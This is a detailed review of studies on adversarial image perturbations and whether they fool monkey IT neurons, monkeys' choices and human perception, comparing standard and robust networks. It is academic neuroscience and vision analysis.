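Yuan and colleagues scored the neurons by training a linear readout on their responses to clean pictures and counting how often it assigned an altered picture to the target category. For people, the success rate is the share of altered pictures they put in the target category. The largest changes had a mean squared error (MSE) of 100 in the first version and 800 in the revision.

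| Success at the largest change | First version (MSE 100) | Revision (MSE 800) |
|---|---|---|
| Human to monkey face, monkey neurons | 32–38% | at most 21% |
| Human to monkey face, people's choices | 24% | at most 64% |
| Human to monkey face, monkeys' choices | 46% and 56% | not reported |
| Object photograph to face, monkey neurons | 20–22% | not reported |
| Noise pattern to face, monkey neurons | not reported | up to 91% |
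| Noise pattern to face, people's choices | not reported | up to 94% |

The noise-to-face results are the highest, but they provide the least evidence of hidden weaknesses. Noise contains no object, so the alteration does not have to overcome evidence for another category. If the alteration draws a faint face into the noise, a person who reports a face is arguably seeing correctly. Object photographs were much harder to turn into faces in the first version, although its changes were also smaller.

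Changing a human face into a monkey face is a better test because the original picture clearly belongs to one category. Even here, an MSE of 800 is a large change. In the first version's picture set, clean human and monkey faces differed by an average MSE of 7,000 and a minimum of 2,500. Distance grows with the square root of the MSE, so a change of 800 covers about a third of the average distance between a human face and a monkey face, and 57% of the smallest. CycleGAN is designed to produce convincing members of the target category, so with changes this large, some altered pictures may contain a good deal of monkey face. Calling people's answers mistakes therefore assumes that the true category has stayed the same.

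The two versions' results are hard to reconcile. In the first, the neural readout classified about a third of the altered human faces as monkey faces at an MSE of 100. In the revision, it did so for at most a fifth, even though the MSE was 800. The rate for people rose instead, from 24% to 64%. Differences in the pictures, neurons, readouts or the way the team calculated the noise could explain this. Whatever the cause, how often the altered images fool the neural readout depends on more than the size of the change.

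The gap between 21% and 64% in the revision is also a reason not to treat a small neural sample as a stand-in for perception. The readout used a limited number of monkey neurons, so it could miss a change that affects people's judgements through the rest of the visual system. Its boundary between the categories came from clean pictures.

#### Control images

A high success rate is informative only if untargeted changes of the same size do much less. In the first version, Yuan and colleagues compared their human-to-monkey pictures with four kinds of control. For monkey P, whose neurons had supplied the model, the success rates at the largest change were:

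| How the team altered the human face | Read as a monkey face |
|---|---|
| Attack on the substitute model | 32% |
| Interpolation with a monkey face | 7% |
| Random Gaussian noise | 3% |
| Attack on ResNet-101 alone | 0% |

The readout also misclassified 2.6% of clean human faces, so attacking ResNet-101 alone had no visible effect on the readout. The fourth control tested whether a person could alter the images as effectively by hand. The team used Photoshop to give the faces wider mouths and narrower noses, features they had noticed in the model's preferred images. At a medium noise level, these edits worked for 1% of the pictures, compared with 23% for the substitute model.

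The team also checked whether the altered pictures still looked like faces, since otherwise a choice between "human" and "monkey" would be meaningless. Another readout, trained to separate faces from 30 categories of objects, classified 98% of the altered pictures as faces. In monkey P, the average altered picture had moved 44% of the way from human to monkey along the direction that best separated the two kinds of face. That is just short of halfway, which fits a success rate of about a third.

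*Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* confirms that attacks designed only on networks transfer poorly to primates, since images made to fool the 14 networks barely affected the monkey neurons or people. Transfer was better in the opposite direction. In the paper's first version, ResNet-101 classified every neuron-based human-to-monkey picture as a monkey face. Imitating the neurons' response to monkey faces therefore fooled the network as a side effect.

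For the change from monkey to human face, the revision's control images do not provide a usable baseline for the neural result. If a readout also labels monkey faces "human" after an untargeted change of the same size, its answers may reflect general damage to the picture, so the success can't be credited to the targeted method. At most noise levels in the first version, the targeted pictures did not do reliably better than the controls, possibly because there were only 40 of them at each level and they varied widely.

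#### Agreement between observers

The two primate measures in the revision agree on the broad order of difficulty. On both, turning noise into a face was easier than turning a human face into a monkey face, and attacks on networks alone had little effect. This agreement does not mean that the same pictures succeed with every observer.

The first version compared the effects of individual pictures across monkeys. The success rates of the 40 human-to-monkey pictures correlated at 0.28 between the two monkeys that did the touchscreen task. How far a picture had shifted monkey P's neurons correlated with those monkeys' choices at 0.24 and 0.12. None of these correlations differed reliably from zero, though 40 pictures are too few to detect a weak relationship. On average, though, pictures designed for monkey P's neurons also shifted the readouts of two other monkeys, with success rates of 35%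 and 38%. The model may have captured what face neurons have in common across monkeys, while responses to a particular picture still varied somewhat between animals.

### Two monkeys at a touchscreen

The touchscreen experiment is the most direct evidence that altered images can change a monkey's decision. Monkeys B5 and O learned to touch one button for a human face and another for a monkey face, and made errors on 5% to 6% of unaltered pictures. Each picture stayed on the screen for one second. Altered pictures made up 5% of the test. The monkeys received a reward for these half the time, whatever they chose, so that the rewards would not teach them an answer. When the alteration was largest, B5 chose "monkey" for 56% of the altered human faces and O did so for 46%.

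A monkey that guessed on every altered face would also score 50%. Noise in general is unlikely to explain the result, because the model-based pictures became more effective with increasing noise much faster than the controls, which were interpolated pictures and pictures made for ResNet-101. But a targeted change could make a face ambiguous without making it look like a monkey. Yuan and colleagues point out that the animals mostly chose "monkey" for some pictures and "human" for others. However, each picture appeared only one to eight times, and with four showings, guessing would produce four identical choices for one picture in eight. The experiment shows that the animals' accuracy fell sharply on these pictures, but it is weaker evidence that they saw a monkey face.

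People did the same task online and were harder to fool. Of the 73 who finished, the team analysed the 40 who scored above 95% on clean pictures, with four people at each noise level. At the largest change, participants chose "monkey" for 24% of the altered human faces, compared with 2% to 6% for the controls and 3% for clean faces. This is well below the rate expected from guessing, so people still classified most of the altered faces as human. Selecting the most accurate participants may have lowered the figure somewhat.

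The first version includes a small experiment, similar to adversarial training, in which Monkey O practised for a month on a mixture of clean and altered pictures and was rewarded for choosing the original category. The attack's success rate on altered human faces that the monkey had not practised on fell from 48% to 27% after a week and to 10% after the month. For altered monkey faces, it fell from 23% to 7%. This shows that the monkey could learn to resist one family of alterations, but not that it became robust in the sense used for networks, because the team made the practice and test pictures with the same unchanged model. An equivalent test would be to record from the trained monkey, fit a new model and attack again.

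The neural recordings came from monkeys P, R and B1, and the choices came from monkeys B5 and O. Because no monkey provided both, the experiment cannot show that a picture changed a monkey's decision by changing the activity of the recorded neurons. It shows only that pictures designed for some monkeys' neurons affected other monkeys' choices.

### Comparing thresholds for people and networks

The revision's comparison with networks uses the size of change at which half of the images move to the target category. To get the networks' decisions, the team averaged the logits, which are the class scores before the softmax, and compared the averages across categories. This can give a different answer from averaging probabilities or taking a vote. For example, if three score differences ("face" minus "noise") are +4, −1.5 and −1.5, their average is +0.33, so the answer is "face". A vote would give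 "noise" by two to one, and so would averaging the probabilities, since "face" would get only 45%. Averaging logits therefore lets one extreme score outweigh the others, whether that score is strongly affected by the image change or strongly resistant to it.

Networks reached the 50% threshold at an MSE of 2.1 and people at 750, a ratio of about 357. The ratio is so large because the MSE squares every change. Taking square roots gives a typical change per pixel of 1.4 steps out of 255 for networks and 27 for people, a ratio of about 19.

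The same ratio holds in ℓ2 distance. The pictures were grey, so the revision counts one value per pixel instead of three, which makes the distance 0.8784 times the square root of the MSE. Networks switch at a distance of about 1.3 and people at about 24. Guo and colleagues put the study's perturbations between 21.4 and 43, which matches MSEs of 200 to 800 if each grey value counts three times, once for each colour channel. Counting three channels multiplies both thresholds by √3, to 2.2 and 42, and leaves their ratio at 19. The choice of channels matters when comparing the thresholds with budgets from studies that used colour images.

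A ratio of 19 still overestimates how much more robust people are, because the two attacks were so unequal. The team had no gradient to follow for people and had to use methods that used no information about the individual observer, including a model of another species' neurons. Yuan and colleagues call their first comparison unfair for the same reason, and describe the distortion they needed as an upper bound on the smallest one that would work.

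The error could be large. As with the IT sites, a cosine of 0.1 between the attack's direction and the true gradient would make people look ten times as robust as they are in ℓ2 distance, and a hundred times in MSE. The true ℓ2 ratio would then be about 1.9 instead of 19. A cosine of 0.05 would remove the gap. These figures only illustrate how much the measured robustness depends on the attack, because nobody knows the actual angle and the calculation assumes that responses change in proportion to the perturbation, which is doubtful for changes this large.

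The human threshold has other weaknesses. It lies near the top of the tested range of 800, where a small error in the success rate can shift it noticeably. It probably also differs between category changes, since 94% of noise patterns had become faces by the end of that range. If observers have only two answers to choose from, as in the first version, they would also score the threshold's 50% by guessing, so a person may reach it when a picture becomes ambiguous, before the picture looks like the target.

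### When models of neurons meet unfamiliar images

The attack on face neurons depends on a model that still predicts their responses well after the image is altered. In the revision, models fitted to neural responses failed to generalise to types of altered image left out of the fitting.

An overlapping team later showed, in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models* (Madan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), that models of IT can fail under much simpler changes. They recorded responses to 8,233 natural images in seven macaques, mostly from IT. They sorted the images by a simple property such as contrast, fitted a model to the three quarters with the lowest values and tested it on the top quarter. For comparison, they fitted models to a random three quarters and tested them on the rest.

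They built these models on eight networks and scored them by the squared correlation between predicted and actual responses, corrected for noise. On images with unfamiliar properties, the models kept between 20% and 66% of their score on randomly chosen images, with the lowest result on highly saturated pictures. Because the score is squared, 20% of it corresponds to about 45% of the correlation, so the models still had some predictive value. None of these pictures contained an adversarial change, and scores also fell when the models used intermediate layers of the networks.

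Madan and colleagues could partly predict the losses from the distance between each test image and its nearest training image, measured as the angle between their features in an object-recognition network. This distance correlated with performance at −0.45. An adversarial image may be very far from the training images by this measure even when it looks almost the same as the original, because the attack searches for small pixel changes that have large effects on a network's features. This is another reason to refit a model to the altered images themselves.

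Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, found that networks trained to resist adversarial noise consistently gave better predictions of neurons on unfamiliar images, as did combinations of several networks. A network's accuracy at recognising objects in unfamiliar natural images was not a reliable guide to how well it predicted neurons. These results support starting an attack on IT from a robust network, and suggest that the ResNet-101 substitute, which was not trained to resist adversarial noise, was a relatively weak way to search for a primate's vulnerabilities.

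### Why the single-site recordings seem to disagree

Guo and colleagues concluded that IT sites are about as sensitive as units in robust networks. In the threshold comparison, primates tolerated changes about 19 times as large as networks did. This seems to contradict Guo and colleagues' conclusion, but the studies differ in almost every choice that affects such a figure.

| | Guo and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
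|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 budget, counting three channels | 1 to 10 | about 21 to 43 in the revision |
| Substitute model | Robust ResNet-50, refitted each day | ResNet-101, fitted once in the first version |
| Goal of the attack on neurons | Largest change at one site | Response pattern of another category |
| Measure of success | Change in spikes, relative to normal variation | Share of images assigned to the target category |

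Refitting alone made a large difference. At ε = 1, the changes Guo and colleagues achieved in IT grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days, as the responses available for refitting rose from 20,000 to 100,000. Yuan and colleagues fixed their model before testing any altered image, so they did not get this gain. They may have needed larger budgets partly because their attack was less efficient and partly because moving many neurons into a set pattern is harder.

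The measures also test different things, since a single site can be highly sensitive even when no picture crosses a category boundary. The recorded sites reversed their category preferences at a budget of 2.5 to 4, whereas half of the pictures changed category for people at about 42 on the same three-channel count, which is 10 to 17 times as large. Some of that gap may reflect real protection between single neurons and a decision. The rest comes from the weaker attack, testing people with images partly designed for monkeys, and comparing a change in one site with a change in a whole judgement.

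Both studies found standard networks more sensitive to altered images than primates. Units in a standard ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as IT sites, and people needed about 19 times the distance that networks did, though both figures are upper estimates. The more surprising result of the single-site work concerned robust networks, so a threshold from networks trained only on ordinary images cannot contradict it. A direct test would apply an attack, refitted daily, to the category pattern of many IT neurons at once, with budgets below 10, and have the same monkeys identify what they see.

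## Whether small perturbations change what people report seeing

Three groups have asked people what they see in pictures altered with the help of networks, but nobody seems to have run such an experiment on monkeys. Elsayed and colleagues used perturbations that fool many networks at once and showed people the altered pictures only briefly. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used much smaller perturbations and let people look for as long as they wanted. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared perturbations from standard and robust networks. Gaziv later led the monkey recording experiments that steered small groups of IT sites.

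| | Elsayed and colleagues | Veerabadran and colleagues | Gaziv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the perturbation | Ten standard networks together | Six standard networks together | One ResNet-50, standard or robust |
| Largest change to any value | 32 out of 255 (40 in one test) | 2, 4, 8 or 16 out of 255 | No separate limit |
| ℓ2 length | Up to 56 (70 in one test) | Up to 3.5, 7, 14 or 28 | 0.1 to 50 |
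| Viewing time | 63–71 ms, then noise patterns | Unlimited | 200 ms, then a blank screen |
| Task | Choose between two categories | Choose between two versions of a picture | Choose among nine categories |
| People | 38 | 389 to 396 in each experiment | 119 |

The ℓ2 lengths in the first two columns are upper limits for pictures of 256 × 256 pixels. On a 224 × 224 picture, the same change to every value would have an ℓ2 length one-eighth shorter.

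### Mistakes at a glance

Elsayed and colleagues had no gradient for the human visual system, so they relied on perturbations transferring from networks to people. A perturbation that fools ten networks is more likely to fool an eleventh, and perhaps a person. They also put a blurring layer in front of the networks, which removes detail away from the centre of gaze as the eye does, to keep the perturbations from depending on detail that people can't see. The resulting pictures fooled two further networks 57% to 89% of the time.

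Each participant saw a picture for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by ten high-contrast noise patterns that interrupt visual processing, and chose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. As a control, the team turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture, which preserves its size and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture. The flipped versions changed the two additional networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images.

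People made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues, who present the same data as their first experiment, report a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points. Accuracy was lower with the upright version in 61 of 91 comparisons. Each person could contribute one comparison per pair of categories. The effect is reliable but small compared with the effect on networks.

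The upright perturbation might cover the parts of the picture that matter, such as a dog's muzzle, while the flipped one does not. To address this, Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures for which both answers were wrong. A participant might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Hiding part of an aeroplane should not favour one animal over the other, yet people chose the targeted category more than half the time for all three pairs of categories. The bias was reliable when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

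The researchers suggested that feedback within the visual system might protect people who have more time. They also said that people might remain vulnerable, but no longer to perturbations made with networks that lack feedback. A later test makes the role of time less clear. When 50 people sorted the cats and dogs with no time limit, they were wrong on 13.5% of the perturbed pictures and 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that part of the original effect may therefore come from perturbations hiding useful parts of the picture.

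### When the choice of answers creates agreement

Someone who sees an aeroplane but may answer only "cat" or "dog" has to pick one, so even a faint resemblance can decide the answer. A dispute over *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) showed how large this problem is. Zhou and Firestone showed people images that networks label with confidence. Most were patterns or static made from scratch rather than altered photographs, so they have no perturbation budget. When people had to guess the network's label from a list of 48, about 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

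Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and pointed out that this figure counts participants rather than answers. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of the images, where chance is 2%, and none of the 335 participants matched it on even half of the images. By Zhou and Firestone's way of counting, about 45% of participants guessing at random would also have counted as agreeing with the network.

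Dujmović and colleagues then showed 200 people ten of the images, each with the network's label and three alternatives. People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were drawn at random, but only 28.5% of the time when the alternatives were chosen to share some visible feature with the image. Chance is 25%. For example, a network labelled an image of a glowing orange curve "volcano", which is an easy guess beside unrelated labels but much less so beside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

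This is a serious problem for any claim that people and networks read such images in the same way. It is less damaging to Elsayed and colleagues' result, because their comparisons kept the same two answers and varied only the perturbation. But the size of a forced-choice effect depends on the alternatives offered, and we can't tell from a choice between two wrong answers what the person would have called the picture.

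### A bias without a lost percept

Veerabadran and colleagues made the forced choice part of the design. On each trial, people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and picked the one that looked more like, say, a cat. The researchers varied what the two versions were, so that each experiment covered a weakness of another:

- **More or less of the true category.** Both pictures show a cat, with one perturbed to look more like a cat to networks and the other less. The question is a natural one, but people might just prefer a sharper picture.
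- **A perturbation and its mirror image.** Neither picture shows a cat. One has a perturbation towards "cat" and the other has the same perturbation flipped left to right. This matches their size, though the unflipped version still looked more distorted.
- **Two different targets.** One version of, for example, an omelette is perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Some participants' questions were about cats and others about trucks, so a general preference for one version cannot explain a bias in both directions.

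In the first experiment, people leaned 3 to 5 percentage points towards the version that the networks favoured, and in the other two they leaned 5 to 7 points. The bias grew with the size of the perturbation but was reliable even at the smallest, a change of at most 2 steps out of 255. In the third experiment, people chose the expected version 52% of the time at that size. A network that was not used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time.

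A side-by-side task can detect an influence far too weak to change what anyone sees, so picking one version of an image as more cat-like 52% of the time is very different from mistaking an omelette for a cat. Suppose that a person's evidence for "cat" minus their evidence for "omelette" is −5.00 for one version and −4.95 for the other. The person calls both versions an omelette. When they are asked which version is more like a cat, however, only the difference of 0.05 matters. If random variation in the comparison has a standard deviation of 1, they pick the second version 52% of the time.

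A few hundred answers would be too few to distinguish 52% from guessing. About 390 people answered 96 questions each, so if the four sizes were equally common, each size received more than 9,000 answers.

Dujmović and colleagues' explanation is that people make educated guesses from features they can see. This could apply here if some perturbations contained visible traces of the target. But Veerabadran and colleagues found no evidence that more conspicuous perturbations produced a larger bias, and the effect did not come from a few unusual pictures. When they asked people what single pictures showed, people made relatively few mistakes, even at 16 steps out of 255. This partly supports the older view, because perturbations from standard networks have a measurable effect on people but barely change their category judgements.

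A further experiment with 396 people compared perturbations from convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbourhoods, with perturbations from self-attention networks, which relate distant parts of an image directly. People favoured the self-attention versions by 10 to 13 percentage points. Those perturbations followed edges in the picture more closely. Self-attention networks are wired less like the visual cortex than convolutional networks are, so the shared sensitivity probably comes from regularities in natural images that people and networks both pick up.

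### Perturbations from robust networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo showed people a picture for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose its category from dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The perturbations came from four ResNet-50 networks: a standard one and three robust ones trained with perturbation budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

#### Setting the goal on the class scores

The search worked on the logits, through the usual cross-entropy loss. With z for the logits and y for a chosen category,

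$$L(x+\delta,\,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

In a disruption attack, y is the original picture's category, and PGD raises the loss. In a targeted attack, y is the category the experimenter wants people to report, and PGD lowers the loss.

Disruption attacks and attacks aimed at a chosen category change the logits differently. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is that category's probability, minus 1 for category y. Suppose a network gives a picture a probability of 0.844 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for car. A disruption attack pushes the cat logit down with a weight of 0.156 and the dog and car logits up with weights of 0.114 and 0.042. It therefore tends to move the picture towards whichever wrong category is already the most likely. An attack aimed at "car" pushes the car logit up with a weight of 0.958 and the cat logit down with a weight of 0.844,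 however little the picture resembled a car at first.

#### Disrupted and redirected answers

At a budget of 30, perturbations from the network trained with a budget of 3 disrupted about 90% of people's answers, meaning that people no longer named the original category. Perturbations of the same length from the standard network had very little effect, and random ones did almost nothing. The supplement to the study's published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, reports that people were wrong on 11.6% of clean pictures and 13.4% of pictures with random perturbations up to a length of 30. The researchers had therefore treated 30 as the edge of the region where human judgement was thought to be stable.

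The 90% figure shows less than it seems to, because someone who recognised nothing in the picture and guessed among nine answers would miss the original category 89% of the time. Disruption alone therefore doesn't show whether a picture looks like a different animal or like nothing in particular.

Targeted attacks can change what people report seeing. At a perturbation budget of 30, people reported the target category about 60% of the time. Gaziv and colleagues compare this with the 11% expected from guessing, but people rarely guess on clear pictures. The error rate on clean pictures was 11.6%, so if errors were spread evenly over the eight wrong answers, each would come up about 1.5% of the time. Blending the picture with a real photograph of the target category, within the same budget, had no effect.

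To rank the sources, the team estimated the budget at which the probability of choosing the target first passed 10%.

| Source of the perturbation | Budget at which 10% of answers are the target |
|---|---|
| Robust network, trained with a budget of 3 | 9 |
| Robust network, trained with a budget of 10 | 11 |
| Blending with a photograph of the target | 47 |
| Robust network, trained with a budget of 1 | 196 |
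| Standard network | Not reached |

The figures of 47 and 196 fall outside the range of 0 to 30 that the researchers say they searched, so they are best read as "much too weak" rather than as measurements. The ranking at the top is more informative. A little adversarial training is not enough to find perturbations that affect people, and increasing the training budget stops helping somewhere between 3 and 10. The network trained with a budget of 10 was also less effective at disrupting people's answers.

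The method did not depend on familiar photographs. People reported the target 51% of the time when the starting pictures showed the same animals but came from other collections, and 55% of the time when they were snapshots and images from the internet. Pictures that began as random noise reached 70%, but many of these didn't look convincing, and noise contains no object to compete with the target. The team also targeted nine new animals, such as koalas and octopuses. The network had no suitable class scores for these, so the team moved each picture's features towards the average features of 60 photographs of the new animal. This also worked, but less strongly.

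#### Inattention and viewing time

Online participants sometimes press a button without looking. To estimate how often, the researchers mixed in pictures of circles and triangles that any attentive person should get right, and corrected each person's results accordingly. On average, participants answered randomly 4.9% of the time. At that rate, a corrected score of 60% corresponds to a raw score of 57.6%, so the correction cannot have produced the effect.

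Viewing time made little difference. At a budget of 20, the disruption seen at 200 milliseconds persisted when people looked for up to 800 milliseconds, and it did not grow much when they looked for only 17. Elsayed and colleagues, by contrast, needed a brief glimpse and a mask to obtain errors. The persistence at longer viewing times makes it less likely that the perturbation exploits an early response that later processing corrects.

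Forced choice could still have inflated the figures. People could not answer "none of these" or "a dog with something odd about it", and each picture needed answers from only two people to enter the analysis. But every picture had the same nine possible answers, and people could choose different animals for the same starting photograph depending on the target, a pattern that guessing from a shortlist would not produce.

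### Whether the picture still shows the same thing

As with the altered faces, counting these answers as disrupted assumes that the photograph still shows its original category. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give two examples where it does not. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet photograph, so "pineapple" is the correct answer for that picture, and they replaced a hermit crab with a strawberry in another. The changes had ℓ2 lengths of 19 and 22.

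A rough calculation shows how much of an image a perturbation of a given size can change. Two natural photographs typically lie about 130 apart, and squared changes add up over pixels, so replacing a fraction f of one photograph with the same region of another takes a perturbation of about 130√f.

| Budget | Share of the picture it can replace | Side of a square that size, in pixels |
|---|---|---|
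| 3 | 0.05% | 5 |
| 9 | 0.5% | 16 |
| 20 | 2.4% | 34 |
| 30 | 5.3% | 52 |

A square 52 pixels wide has room for a small but recognisable frog, so the network's perturbations could be drawing one. The comparison with blended photographs does not rule this out, because blending spreads the budget thinly over the whole picture. A stricter control would be to paste a small animal into the photograph within the same budget and ask people the same question. If pasted frogs led to many fewer "frog" answers than the network's perturbations, that would show that the perturbations do something more efficient than adding an object.

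The results at lower budgets are harder to explain by a real change in the picture's content. At a budget of 9, pasting covers a square only 16 pixels wide, and a change spread evenly over the picture moves each value by about 6 steps out of 255. People still reported the target about 10% of the time, several times more often than one would expect from clean pictures. But the effect is largest where the picture's content may really have changed, and most people still don't report the target when the change is small.

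Even if the objection is right, people did change their answers within a distance of 30, so human judgements are not stable everywhere in that range. But the objection undermines the claim that those answers are errors like a network's. The effect was stable across viewing times, which fits the objection, because looking longer should not help if the picture now contains good evidence for a frog.

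Tramèr and colleagues also show that resisting large changes can be a fault. They altered handwritten digits within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 until people read a different digit, and asked 40 people to label the results. A mathematical proof guaranteed that one network would keep the correct original label for 87% of test digits under any change within that budget. On 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand, this network agreed with people 12% of the time, because it kept giving the original label. If a person switches labels at a budget of 30 and a network doesn't, the network is not necessarily better at recognizing the image.

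### People compared with a second network

Gaziv and colleagues compared people with a second network of the same kind as the one used to design the perturbation, but trained from a different random start. Comparing people with the first network would be unfair, because the perturbation came from a white-box attack on that network, and nobody can run such an attack on a person.

In this comparison, disrupting people at the same rate as the robust network took about twice the perturbation budget. The ratio was far larger for standard networks, because perturbations generated from one standard network transferred to a second but hardly affected people.

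Even the factor of two may overstate how robust people are. The second network shares its architecture, training photographs and training method with the first, and a person shares none of these. A perturbation designed on the first network should therefore be better matched to the second network than to a person. If its alignment with the person's most sensitive direction is half its alignment with the second network's, that would account for the whole difference. The researchers describe their success rates as lower bounds for this reason, and expect better models of human vision to find smaller perturbations that work.

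The opposite error is also possible. If the perturbations work on people by drawing real objects, the comparison measures how much of an animal each observer needs to see before naming it, and provides little evidence about hidden weaknesses. A model can also steer people's answers without sharing their category boundaries. The robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested could not predict people's choices on pictures designed to make two such classifiers disagree.

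The human results narrow the gap between the budget needed to change a single neuron's response and the budget needed to change what people report. Guo and colleagues reversed the preferences of single IT sites with budgets of 2.5 to 4, while the estimate from altered faces was that people's judgements switched at about 42. With a better source of perturbations, people's answers begin to shift at 9, and most match the target category by 30. Changing a person's report still takes a larger budget than making a single site respond as if to another category, but part of the earlier gap was due to a weaker attack.

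### Perturbations that help people

The same search can run in the other direction. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, used robust ResNet-50 networks to make pictures easier to recognise. They raised the logit of the correct category, z_y, and in some experiments also lowered the average logit of the others:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\; z_y(x+\delta) - \frac{\alpha}{C-1}\sum_{c\ne y} z_c(x+\delta),$$

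where C is the number of categories and α is 0 or 1. With α = 0, the search could in principle raise every logit together, which would leave the probabilities unchanged. Setting α to 1 rewards only a lead over the other categories.

In the first test, 62 people sorted photographs into 16 kinds of animal after seeing each for 17 milliseconds. They were right on 75% of the original pictures and 84% of those enhanced with a budget of 20. Three ordinary photo-enhancement methods had no significant effect, although they changed the pictures more, by 26 to 106 on average. The enhancement didn't change the correct answer, so the result doesn't depend on counting a reasonable answer as a mistake. However, a budget of 20 is still large enough to alter a scene. In one photograph of an antelope, the perturbation blurred or nearly erased the buffalo behind the antelope.

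The learning experiments used smaller changes and a more demanding measure. Beginners learned to distinguish four kinds of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or two kinds of colon tissue. During training, some of them saw enhanced pictures, with a perturbation budget that started at 8 and halved after each block of 16 trials until it reached zero. They also began with pictures classed as easy based on the network's logits. The final test used new, unaltered pictures chosen at random.

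| Task | Gain in accuracy above chance | Reduction in training time |
|---|---|---|
| Moths | 58% | 20% |
| Skin lesions | 72% | 23% |
| Colon tissue | 33% | 22% |

Accuracy on the moth pictures rose from 47% to 60%, compared with 25% for guessing. The gain came partly from selecting easy pictures, but people who saw enhanced pictures without that selection still reached 58%. When the team shuffled the enhanced pictures so that the help no longer faded over time, people reached 53%.

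This is some of the best evidence that robust networks find features people can use. The final test used no altered pictures, so neither a pasted object nor a convenient set of answers can explain the result. In the moth pictures, the perturbation enlarged distinctive wing spots, which learners could then look for in other pictures. Talbot and colleagues warn that strong enhancement can also mislead, because it made benign moles look like uniform blobs, hiding much of their natural variety. The enhancement helped because people responded sensibly to clearer features, so the experiment does not show that they have a hidden flaw.

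Another approach studies differences between people. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes pictures generated so that a network is undecided between two categories, such as frog and turtle or crab and insect. People took longer to answer on the pictures they disagreed about more. Fitting a network to the whole group's answers raised its accuracy in predicting them by about 4%, and fitting it to one person added about 2%. The researchers then used the individual models to choose pictures meant to push particular people towards particular answers. Because these pictures are ambiguous from the start, they reveal little about how far a clear photograph must change to alter what people report. But a model fitted to one person is the nearest available substitute for that person's gradient, and applying it to small perturbations of clear photographs could tighten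 the estimates for humans.

### Monkeys' own choices

The touchscreen experiment by Yuan and colleagues is still the main test of monkeys' choices about altered pictures, and it used faces and a model based on a standard network. The later recordings by Gaziv and colleagues used a robust network, but the animals only had to keep their gaze still. Mehrer and colleagues did measure choices, but they changed IT activity with electric currents instead of perturbing a clear photograph.

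Their matching task could be adapted to test this in animals. When the picture to be matched lay exactly between the two choices, the animal received a reward at random on half the trials, so that it would not learn a preference. Replacing that picture with a photograph perturbed using a robust network would show whether the animal's choices shift at the perturbation budgets that affect people. Recording from IT during the same trials would show whether the choices shift on the trials when the neurons' responses do.

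## Whether robust networks see images as primates do

Guo and colleagues found that units in robust networks are about as hard to disturb as IT sites. Sensitivity measures only how far a response can move, not which images move it, so this finding doesn't show that robust networks and primates represent images in the same way. Suppose that images have two pixels, and that one observer responds to the brightness of the left pixel and another to the brightness of the right. A perturbation of length 0.1 can change either response by at most 0.1. If both pixels vary equally across photographs, the two observers have the same normalised sensitivity at every perturbation budget. Yet they could rank a set of photographs in unrelated orders, and the perturbation that most changes one observer's response would have no effect on the other's.

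### Steering neurons with a standard and a robust network

Perturbations from robust networks can change what people report seeing, and Gaziv and colleagues used a robust ResNet-50 to steer activity at chosen IT sites. Both results suggest some likeness between robust networks and primate vision, but a direct comparison with a standard network is more informative. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*. They recorded from face patches, the parts of IT that respond strongly to faces, in two macaques. They fitted two models to each site's responses to 800 photographs, one using the features of a standard ResNet-50 and the other using those of a robust one. The two models were almost equally accurate at many sites on photographs left out of the fitting.

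The team then chose the five most reliable sites and tested whether the models could control them. They used feature accentuation, which starts from a photograph and changes it along a model's gradient until the predicted response reaches a set level. From each of ten photographs they made a series of 11 images, with predicted responses ranging from below to above the original's. The monkey saw these images the next day. If a model correctly captures what drives a site, the site's firing should rise steadily along each series.

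| Average correlation between intended and recorded responses | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey 1 | 0.470 | 0.855 |
| Monkey 2 | 0.308 | 0.711 |

Squaring these figures suggests that the robust network controlled roughly 73% and 51% of the variation in firing, and the standard network roughly 22% and 9%. The robust network's images emphasised coherent face contours, while the standard network's changed textures such as hair and fur.

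A correlation shows whether responses follow the intended order, but not how large they are. The robust network may also have needed larger perturbations to reach the same predicted response, as the robust models tested by McNeal and Ratan Murty did. If so, its images may have controlled the neurons better partly because it changed the photographs more.

A second test by Prince and colleagues largely avoids this problem. They made images for which one model predicted strong firing and the other weak firing, so they tested both models on the same images. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the recordings.

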